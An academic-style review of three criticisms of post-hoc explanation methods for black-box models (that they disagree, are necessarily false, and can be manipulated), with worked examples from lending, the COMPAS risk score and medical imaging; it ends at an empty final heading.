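# Disagreement, falsity and manipulability: three criticisms of explainable AI and what they mean for using black-box models

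## Explanation methods for black-box models and the three criticisms

Explainable AI is the research field that tries to tell people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. Demand for such explanations is strongest when the output decides something about a person and nobody can follow the calculation behind it. In the standard example, a bank's model turns an applicant's income, debts, job history and perhaps a hundred other facts into a risk score, and the bank refuses the loan because of that score.

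The applicant, the bank and the bank's regulator may all want a lending decision explained, but for different purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things the applicant could use: an understanding of the decision, grounds to contest it, and some idea of what to change before applying again. The bank wants customers to accept its decisions and developers to find mistakes in the model. It also wants to keep its lending criteria private, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling a customer that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan discloses the bank's threshold. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, says that financial supervisors want to check that a model's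 outputs are appropriate and hold the firm accountable for them, and that they worry about discrimination or underpriced risk going unnoticed. An explanation about the applicant's income may therefore help the applicant a good deal but give the supervisor almost no information about how the model treats women.

Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". None of the methods below can answer the second question, because they describe the model, and the model may rely on factors that correlate with bad debts without causing them.

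### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. Publishing a secret function would not make it any less complicated. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of the uses of AI that 118 firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Nobody can comprehend the sum of several hundred such trees, even though each one is small enough for anyone to read.

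One response is to avoid black-box models and use inherently interpretable ones, which are simple or constrained enough for a person to read directly, so the model is its own explanation. Rudin gives the example of a list of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that someone has to verify the claim that a model is inherently interpretable. For example, researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, as explanations of its output, but later studies cast doubt on that.

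The other response leaves the black box unchanged and uses a separate procedure after training to explain its outputs. These explanations are called post-hoc. The four methods at the centre of the dispute are all local, meaning that they explain one decision at a time.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME on the idea that even a very crooked function may look nearly straight close to a single point. LIME looks for a simple model that imitates the black box in that neighbourhood:

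$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the case to explain, $f$ is the black-box model, $G$ is a family of simple models (usually linear ones) and $g$ is a candidate from that family. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as an altered case $z$ gets further from $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and $\xi(x)$ is the winning candidate, which serves as the explanation. For linear explanations the error is a weighted sum of squares:

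$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-D(x,z_i)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl[g(z_i')-f(z_i)\bigr]^2$$

$N$ is the number of altered cases, $z_i$ is one of them, and $z_i'$ is a simplified description of it in ones and zeros. The exponential is the weight $\pi_x(z_i)$, where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME describes the case as a set of components that are present or absent, such as the words in a document. It removes a random selection of them, converts the result back into a full input, and records the black box's output, repeating this a few thousand times. It then selects a small number of components, at most $K$, and fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original case, and uses its coefficients as the explanation.

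LIME needs only the black box's outputs, so it works on secret models and on complicated ones. It is also fast. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. But someone has to choose $D$, $\sigma$ and $K$, and the samples are random. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that if the model is highly non-linear even inside the neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear explanation. It suggests estimating the quality of the fit and showing that estimate to the user.

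### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from game theory. Shapley values are a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed jointly. SHAP treats the features as players, and the winnings are the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

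where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ and $|F|$ count their members. The value $v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$ is the output one would expect from the model $f$ knowing only the applicant's values $x_S$ on the features in $S$, with $z$ standing for a randomly drawn applicant. The bracket is therefore the change in expected output on learning feature $i$ as well. The fraction in front averages that change over every order in which one could learn the features.

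Suppose a model uses only two features, income and debt, and gives the average applicant a score of 0.70 and a particular applicant 0.20. The expected score for this applicant is 0.60 if only the income is known and 0.50 if only the debt is known. Learning the income first lowers the expected score by 0.10, and learning it second lowers it by 0.30, so income's share is the average, −0.20. The same calculation gives debt a share of −0.30. The two shares add up to the full drop from 0.70 to 0.20.

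Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of adding up contributions that meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature whose effect grows or stays the same from one model to another does not lose credit. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once $v$ is fixed, but not what it means for a feature to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two standard choices. The first fills in the unknown features from other people's records, whether or not those values fit this applicant. The second averages only over people who match the applicant on the known features. The two give the same result when the features are independent, but generally differ otherwise.

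Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, in a town where postcode determines income exactly. The "regardless" choice gives postcode no credit, while the "matching" choice gives it half, because learning the postcode is as informative as learning the income. An applicant who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood would therefore get opposite answers from two correct applications of the same formula.

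SHAP needs the model's outputs and data on other applicants. It also needs computational shortcuts, since twenty features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, fits a regression like LIME's, with the weights set so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

### Gradient explanations

If the model is a neural network, there is a more direct route. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels of an image $I_0$ mattered to the network's score $S_c$ for a class $c$, such as "dog". Near $I_0$ they replaced the score with a straight-line approximation,

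$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

where $I$ is a nearby image, $b$ is a constant and $w$ holds one slope per pixel. A pixel with a steep slope is one where a small change moves the score a lot. A single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes at once.

Gradient explanations have stricter requirements than LIME. Someone needs access to the model's derivatives, and those derivatives have to exist and be useful. Boosted trees, the most common type of model in the Bank of England survey, have no useful gradient explanation because their score moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Even for a smooth model, a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. If an applicant's income is far too low, another £100 may make no difference to the score, and the gradient for income will then be near zero even though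 doubling the income would reverse the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues set aside the question of how much each feature contributed. Their example is an applicant who earned £30,000, was refused, and would have got the loan on £45,000. To find such a statement they hold the model fixed and search for an altered case $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

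where $x$ is the real applicant, $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing $y'$. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues count that as an advantage, since an applicant may prefer several options. Their optimiser used the model's derivatives, though a search could get by on outputs alone.

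Unlike the other methods, a counterfactual gives an explanation that anyone with access to the model can check by feeding in $x'$ and seeing whether the decision changes. But which counterfactual the search returns depends on how $d$ measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would move each student to the average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance for $d$, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far outside the range of real grades, and an exam score of 20.6. After they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, it returned a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The student would work on grades after reading the first result but retake the exam after reading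 the second.

The same experiment showed how counterfactuals can mislead someone checking for discrimination. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's treatment of them depended on race. Those for white students didn't change race, but race could still have affected their scores, because a counterfactual includes only some of the facts a decision depends on.

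### Fidelity and faithfulness

An easy way to judge an explanation is to measure its fidelity, which is how often its predictions match the black box's on the same cases. This works for explanations that make their own predictions, such as a surrogate model (a simple model built to imitate the black box). Most people, however, want faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They found no consistent formal definition of it in the literature.

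High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and has no access to race. In the data Rudin describes, both features correlate with race, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce most of the model's predictions. The surrogate would have high fidelity, but its explanation that the model predicts a person's rearrest because they are Black would be false. An explanation can also be faithful but have low fidelity. For example, a gradient may be exactly right about the slope at an applicant's position and still poorly predict the model's output at an income £10,000 higher.

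Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, but the highlights would not show how the model reached it. An experiment can therefore show that explanations help people without showing that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any simplification fails in some cases and a single counterexample is easy to find.

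### The three criticisms

The first criticism is that explanation methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists who had seen explanations of the same prediction differ on which features mattered most, how they ranked, and the direction of each feature's effect. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another.

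A second criticism is that the explanations are necessarily false. Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the model must misdescribe it somewhere, because otherwise the explanation could replace the model.

The third criticism is that explanations can be manipulated. A bank that expects a refused customer to challenge its decision has no incentive to reveal how its model really works. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that because one decision has many possible explanations, the bank can pick whichever suits it without being detected. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a woman she needed more income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but withholds the equally true explanation that the model would have accepted her if she were a man.

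The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024) discusses these criticisms together in *SIDEs*. She does not accept that falsehood alone condemns an explanation, since science makes good use of deliberate distortion, but she does write that the criticisms have "started to undermine the deployment of black-box models". Adoption figures can test that claim. In the Bank of England survey published the same year, 75% of firms already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Of the firms using it, 81% employed some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values. These figures do not suggest that firms are retreating from AI. However, firms rated only 16% of their uses as highly material, and a survey of existing uses cannot count the models that a cautious bank never deployed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do call poor explainability an obstacle to adoption, but mostly because firms do not know how the models work, which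 would hold them back even without the criticisms of SHAP. Sullivan's claim is therefore doubtful for British finance in 2024, though it is more believable as a description of where the academic argument was heading.

### Three conclusions

If all three criticisms are right, one might conclude that the explanation is unreliable, that the model is unreliable, or that nobody should use the model. Writers on the subject often move from one of these conclusions to the next as if it followed. Rudin reasons that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, "and thus one cannot trust the original black box". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of the randomness in LIME, likewise holds that uncertainty in an explanation raises concerns about the model's reliability.

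Sometimes an unstable explanation plainly should not count against the model. If a bank runs LIME twice on one application and gets two different lists of features, the difference comes from LIME's random samples, and the model's score for that applicant is the same both times. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, distinguish between a model that predicts wrongly, an explanation method that misdescribes the model, and explanations that conflict although each is faithful. They also note, in the critics' favour, that a model's behaviour may change abruptly between similar people, and faithful explanations will then change abruptly too. An unstable explanation is therefore a reason to investigate the model, though the model may turn out not to be at fault.

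Rudin can be read more charitably as saying that if the explanation was the only reason to trust a model, losing it leaves no reason. A bank usually has other reasons, because it can compare predictions with what borrowers went on to repay. This partly answers Rudin, but accuracy on past cases can also mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME exposed a fault in the model by showing that it relied on words like "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject but appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly always those about atheism.

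Whether to use a model also depends on the alternatives and on who bears the risk. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's rule that no black box should be used for decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This rule would exclude many black boxes even if SHAP were flawless. Bordt and colleagues would forbid black boxes only if society is absolutely unwilling to leave their deployers any discretion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow complex models that perform better, with safeguards. These positions differ much more over policy than over how well LIME works.

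The evidence is more relevant to some of the three conclusions than to others. Philosophical arguments and mathematical proofs can establish limits on what any explanation conveys. For example, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradient and counterfactual explanations are uninformative about a model if one knows only that it is differentiable. Researchers have also tested explanation methods on models whose workings they knew, measured how often the methods disagree, and built models to fool the methods. All of this evidence is mainly about the explanations and only indirectly about the models. Experiments with human subjects test whether explanations lead people to rely on a model when they shouldn't. The case for abandoning black boxes depends more on comparisons of their accuracy with that of interpretable models. The decisions of regulators and courts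 show which of these considerations have mattered in practice.

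## The argument that explanations must be false

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is that they "must be wrong", however good the software. By an explanation she means a second model that imitates most of what the black box does. Rudin makes the argument in a few sentences, and it has five steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would be equal to the black box, so people could keep the explanation and discard the black box.
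2. An explanation simple enough to be worth having is not equal to the black box, so it is wrong about the black box for some inputs.
3. A user cannot know for certain whether the explanation of a particular case is one of the wrong ones.
4. The user therefore cannot trust the explanation.
5. The user therefore cannot trust the black box.

In her example, the explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, but real methods may do worse. Sullivan cites a 2019 comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement and LIME often scored lower.

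However, a bank has both models, so it can run both on every applicant and withhold the explanation whenever their outputs differ. Out of 10,000 refusals, it would withhold about 1,000 explanations. This check cannot detect an explanation that reaches the right output for the wrong reasons, and any number of the remaining 9,000 could have this fault. The 90% figure therefore does not count the more serious kind of error, which Rudin illustrates with a case from criminal justice.

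### ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. COMPAS is secret, and according to Rudin, ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may well not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. She says this may be the main flaw that criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis.

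A toy case shows how a linear model can pick up an effect of race that isn't there. Suppose a risk score is 9 for anyone under 25 and 3 for everyone else, and takes no account of race. The data happen to contain Black defendants aged 20 and 40 and white defendants aged 30. Now consider the formula

$$\text{score}=3-0.3\,(\text{age}-30)+3B$$

where $B$ is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one. It gives 9, 3 and 3 for the three groups, which is exactly right. Its fidelity on these data is 100%, yet it attributes three points to being Black. The true score drops suddenly at 25, a straight line cannot do that, and the race term makes up the difference. The formula fails only on a kind of person missing from the data: for a white 20-year-old it predicts 6, and the true score is 9.

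Anyone able to query COMPAS could discover the mistake by entering the details of that white 20-year-old, but Rudin points out that outsiders may not be able to query it. She also reports that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Her main example of a false explanation therefore concerns a model that is secret but not especially complicated, and publication would have settled the dispute. The example is weaker evidence about a complicated model that auditors can query as often as they like.

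Rudin's criticism shows that ProPublica's inference was unsound, but not that COMPAS ignores race. Even a score that ignores race can rate Black defendants as riskier on average if it relies on features that correlate with race.

Part of her remedy is to call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's linear model might have been unobjectionable under either name, since it did describe how the scores varied across defendants. The error was to read it as a description of how COMPAS calculated them.

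### Which explanations have to be wrong

The claim that a perfect explanation would make the black box redundant holds when the explanation is a surrogate for the whole model. If a three-line rule list gave the same answer as a forest of boosted trees for every possible applicant, the bank could use the rule list instead.

Rudin's argument doesn't hold for local explanations, which describe only part of a model's behaviour. Suppose a lender's model applies one linear formula to applicants earning under £30,000 and a different one to everyone else. For an applicant on £20,000, a linear explanation fitted to nearby applicants could recover the first formula exactly. That explanation would contain no error, but it couldn't replace the model because it gives no predictions for applicants earning £30,000 or more. Most black boxes are more complicated than this, so LIME's linear explanation will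 usually be somewhat inaccurate. How inaccurate depends on the model, and we can't work it out from Rudin's argument alone.

A counterfactual fits the argument even less well, because it makes a checkable claim about one input rather than approximating the model. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, uses this point against the philosophers Durán and Jongsma, who argued that explanation tools lead to an infinite regress, since if we need a tool to justify trusting the black box, we need something else to justify trusting the tool. Buijsman answers that a counterfactual needs no further justification because it correctly identifies the smallest change that reverses the output, given a stated measure of distance.

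That is nearly right. The change does reverse the decision, but it may not be the smallest one that would, because the result can depend on where the search starts. Buijsman also says that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered, correctly represent part of the model's behaviour. This is less secure, since researchers have to test whether a given heatmap method reflects the model's behaviour.

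A true explanation can also be nearly useless. Buijsman observes that if a heatmap highlights a shovel, the viewer will think of a shovel, while the model may have been responding to its colour, its shape or some mixture of features that has no name. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps that look essentially the same, one giving the network's evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and the other its evidence for a transverse flute. The maps may accurately show which parts of the image the network uses, but they do not explain why it assigns one label rather than another.

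Rudin likewise objects that a counterfactual can be true without being the one a person needs. Her example is a loan applicant who could have qualified by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. Both counterfactuals are true, but the applicant needs the one that is easier for her. The bank doesn't know which that is, and she may not know either until she has tried, for example by asking for a raise. There are also proofs that a true counterfactual can leave almost everything about a model undetermined.

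The claim that explanations must be wrong is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover all post-hoc methods. Rudin could make a weaker claim instead, that every explanation simpler than the model either misdescribes it somewhere or leaves much of it out. Leaving things out is a less serious fault than misdescribing the model, at least when the user knows about the omission.

### Whether distrust carries over to the model

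In the last step of the argument, Rudin moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. But a bank can also judge its model by repayment records, so this step needs a reason why a bad explanation should outweigh those records.

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that 5% of the models that pass a check against repayment records have a hidden fault. If the bank then learns that LIME garbles a tenth of its explanations whatever model it is explaining, the figure should stay at 5%, because LIME garbles the explanations of sound models just as often. Seeing a strange explanation for this particular model is another matter. If a faulty model yields a strange explanation half the time and a sound model yields one a tenth of the time, then after seeing one the probability of a fault is

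$$\frac{0.05\times 0.5}{0.05\times 0.5+0.95\times 0.1}\approx 0.21$$

A particular odd result from an unreliable explanation method may therefore be quite good evidence against a model, even though the method's general unreliability is not. Rudin partly concedes that such results can be informative. She describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model would have revealed this, "or even an explainable model". It is hard to see how an explainable model could have revealed it if nobody can trust explanations.

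Other philosophers think a track record is enough by itself. Buijsman discusses an argument by Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain how lithium stabilises mood. Trials showed that the drugs helped, and London would judge algorithms the same way. Buijsman objects that a diagnostic model is more like the doctor than the drug, because it takes over part of the doctor's job. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it to a particular patient.

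Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also compares the model with a doctor, but is more favourable to black boxes. In his example, a neuroradiologist defends a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to amyloid plaques on the scan, her training on thousands of scans and her highly accurate record. Peters thinks most people would accept this, and that a black box with a heatmap could in principle offer the same things. The comparison works only if the heatmap marks what the model relied on, but it does show how little people normally ask to know of the reasoning inside someone's head.

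Rudin has better reasons for distrusting COMPAS than the falsity of its explanations. The score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that separately, and she suspects many don't know this. The calculation also needs more than 130 factors, which people type in by hand. If each entry independently had a 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one. A validation study using forms with the same error rate would reflect these errors in its accuracy figure, but that doesn't help a prisoner whose own form is wrong, who needs to see what the court entered and how much it affected his score.

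### Explanations as idealizations

If being false somewhere made an explanation untrustworthy, much of physics would be untrustworthy too. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact, which is untrue of every real gas. But at low pressure and high temperature, the interactions have almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can account for the interactions by adding terms to the equation, and under those conditions the extra terms are almost zero. Students can also learn from the false assumption which facts about gases they can ignore.

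Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealization. Fleisher (2022) used the idea to defend explainable AI, and Sullivan reports his three reasons for classing LIME and similar methods as idealizations. First, their explanations are simple enough to follow. Second, they show which features made a difference by treating the others as if they had no effect. Third, they focus on one causal pattern in the model, which for a refused applicant is the pattern among people much like her. On this view, LIME's falsehoods serve a purpose, and the difference between its calculations and a neural network's is no more an objection to LIME than the missing interactions are to the gas law.

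Some deliberate distortions are harmful. Sullivan's example is a nitrogen pollution model from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. It was harmful because it distorted something that affected the answer to the question people were asking.

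LIME also differs from the gas law in that, as Rudin complains of explanations generally, users cannot tell where it is wrong. A physicist knows roughly when the gas law fails and switches to another equation at high pressure, but a loan applicant given a list of three features does not know how far from her own case the list stops being accurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that explanations depart from the truth but holds that they remain valuable as long as people know where and how they do so. This condition is reasonable, but Rudin says users cannot meet it.

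The same paper argues that an interpretable model is also a simplification, of the world rather than of another model, so anyone who accepts one kind of imperfect fit should accept the other. The parallel is fair but incomplete, because someone using a black box with an explanation has to worry about two gaps, one between the model and the world and one between the explanation and the model. An interpretable model has only the first gap, so, as Rudin puts it, there is one model to troubleshoot instead of two.

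### Sullivan's tests for idealization

Sullivan thinks Fleisher does not ask whether the methods succeed as idealizations or only aim to. Her framework for finding out has four stages.

Judging whether a distortion matters begins with the explanation's purpose, since a distortion that is harmless for one purpose may make the explanation useless for another. The LIME paper, for instance, gave user trust as its aim. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, while other people trust a decision only after following the reasoning, so an explanation that suits one group may not suit the other.

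Next, researchers have to identify and justify the practice of idealization they are using. Sullivan adopts the minimalist practice that the philosopher Michael Strevens described. It keeps the few factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't, as the gas law does.

The third stage is to turn the ideals behind that practice into rules that someone can test. She considers three, writing $b$ for the black box and $e$ for the explanation model. The rule she calls *map* requires the two to agree on every input:

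$$\forall x:\; b(x)=e(x)$$

The *elimination* rule concerns one decision at a time. Let $X$ be all the features of the case and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any group $Y$ of those features must leave the black box's decision unchanged:

$$\forall Y\subset I_e:\; b(X-Y)=b(X)$$

The *prob* rule relaxes either of these by asking only that it hold with a probability above some threshold $t$:

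$$\forall x:\; P(\text{rule}(x))>t$$

Suppose LIME explains a refusal by income and debt, and the model has 98 other features. The explanation passes *elimination* only if the refusal stands after any combination of the 98 is removed. Testing combinations matters because the refusal may stand when either of two features is removed but change when both are. There are about $3\times10^{29}$ combinations, so in practice a tester would have to sample them. The tester would also have to decide what to put in place of a removed feature, which is the same choice that makes SHAP values ambiguous.

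The last stage concerns what the user sees, because an idealization that passes every mathematical test still fails if it misleads the user. Physicists know where the gas law is idealized, but most people who receive a LIME explanation know nothing about how LIME works.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fall short mainly at the stage of rules. They fail *map* because they agree imperfectly with the black box. They might pass a probabilistic version of it, but she thinks that even 80% may be too low for anyone who wants to know the actual reason for a decision, not just a probable one. For someone debugging a model, a probable reason may be enough. She knows of no experiment that tests *elimination*. Her doubts about it rest on studies in which researchers built models that hid their most important feature from LIME and SHAP, and on others in which tiny changes to the input greatly changed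 the explanation.

Sullivan therefore infers her verdict on *elimination* from other people's experiments. A model built to deceive LIME shows that LIME can fail, but not that it often fails on a lender's ordinary model. The *map* rule has a different drawback, which is that a simple explanation that passed it could replace the black box outright, making it the redundant explanation in Rudin's argument. *Elimination* is therefore the more promising rule for a defender of idealization. But Sullivan suggests that a method may have to satisfy both rules, and if so, no explanation could pass unless the black box was already unnecessary.

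Counterfactual methods are the least accurate about the world, by design. Sullivan distinguishes understanding a decision from recourse, which means learning how to get a different one. A counterfactual used for understanding only has to be right about the model and may ignore how features affect one another in real life, but one used for recourse has to be right about the world as well. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she needs £5,000 more income. She changes jobs to get it, and the model refuses her again because she no longer has eight years with the same employer. The bank's statement was true of the model, which would have accepted her if only her income had changed, but it was bad advice because it ignored what else would change with her job.

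Avoiding such advice would require a model of how the features cause one another, and Sullivan cites a survey which found that most work on recourse does not attempt one. She thinks a method that estimates these causal links with probabilities may succeed. The purposes of understanding and recourse can also conflict. If the applicant's race made the biggest difference to the decision, an explanation meant for understanding has to mention it, but one meant for recourse has to leave it out because the applicant cannot change it. Sullivan would allow the omission as long as the bank makes clear that it is offering a recommendation and not the reason for the refusal.

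To address this problem, Sullivan suggests using several methods together. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds whose assumptions contradict each other, because each is good at something the other is not. An auditor could likewise combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, which would also make it harder for a single trick to fool all of them. The auditor would first need a way to weigh the methods when they conflict. Sullivan also warns that several explanations can confuse and overload people, so she doubts that this approach would suit anyone except engineers and auditors.

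### Explanations or clinical trials

In medicine, the strongest critics of explanations have mostly not called for abandoning black-box models. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, accept nearly everything Rudin says about explanations. They call the understanding a post-hoc explanation gives "ersatz", because the doctor feels she understands the model better when she doesn't. But they deny that this is a reason to distrust the model. A regulator can test whether a device is safe and effective, as it does with drugs, and many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing much about the trials behind them.

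Babic and colleagues complain that regulators have not been demanding that kind of evidence. Most AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by then went through a procedure that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually with no clinical trial. They would put the effort into trials, at least for riskier devices. They add that requiring good explanations could do harm, because it would exclude models too complex to approximate well, and these may be the most accurate ones for images or genetic data.

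Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, reach a similar position. They recommend rigorous validation, both on data from the hospitals that supplied the training data and on data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explainability. They still see a use for explanations. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, she recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Someone auditing a system sees thousands of cases and can tolerate some wrong explanations, unlike a doctor with one patient.

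*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that the doctor can benefit too. It grants that explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, but replies that human experts' accounts of their own judgments often don't match how they reached them either. Its main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw heatmaps as well as the system's output. With the heatmaps, they followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong.

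If that result holds up elsewhere, it counters the claim that false explanations are useless. It doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful, and Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also cite studies with less favorable results, including some in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine and one in which the team did worse with explanations than without. They call for more research into when explanations help, and suggest safeguards such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The comparison with human experts is less convincing than the experiment, because colleagues can question a radiologist who gives a dubious reason but can't question a heatmap.

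*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hospital does not have to choose between explanation and validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and they often recruit patients who differ from the people doctors treat. Cinà and colleagues would therefore use explanations before a trial to discard models that rely on something clinically absurd. They also think the usefulness of an explanation depends on the data. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney. But when an explanation of a prediction from health records singles out body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor knows what those are and can judge whether they are plausible. Plausibility doesn't show that the explanation is true, however, so she would not catch a false explanation that named two plausible measurements.

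### What an accurate model reveals about a disease

Validation also has a weakness, illustrated in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026). The paper is about scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about what it predicts. It describes neural networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays and did well on held-out data. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The positive and negative images came from different sources with different markers. Researchers confirmed that the networks used the markers by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

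Testing at other hospitals exposed that fault, as Ghassemi and colleagues would hope. Oh and Jin then consider a fault that no such test could expose. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture and a model that detects disease would make the same predictions at all of them, so researchers couldn't distinguish the models by their accuracy. They would need an image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, which they would have to obtain deliberately, by altering an image or finding a ward that positions everyone the same way.

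A faithful explanation could help here by showing that the model relies on posture, but the radiologist would have to use their own knowledge to recognise this as a mistake, since posture is not disease. A supporter of validation might answer that a model is good enough if it works at every hospital. This is fair as long as hospitals don't change how they position patients.

In Oh and Jin's final case, neither the model nor the explanation is at fault. Two models predict a disease perfectly, one by steps that mirror the biology and the other by quite different steps, and each has a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has only one of the models cannot tell which kind it is, because accuracy compares the model's outputs with the disease's outcomes and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, but neither compares the model's steps with the biology. If she has other knowledge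 to check the explanation against, she can treat it as a hypothesis worth testing, but not as a finding. Babic and colleagues, though hostile to explanations, allow them the same role in research.

So even a perfectly true explanation of the model would not be enough for a scientist, and replacing the black box with a readable model would not change that. A readable rule linking age to rearrest does not prove that youth causes crime. Rudin agrees that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship. A refused borrower is in an easier position because she wants to know why the bank's model refused her, and a faithful explanation of the model gives her the reason.

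### Which models to use

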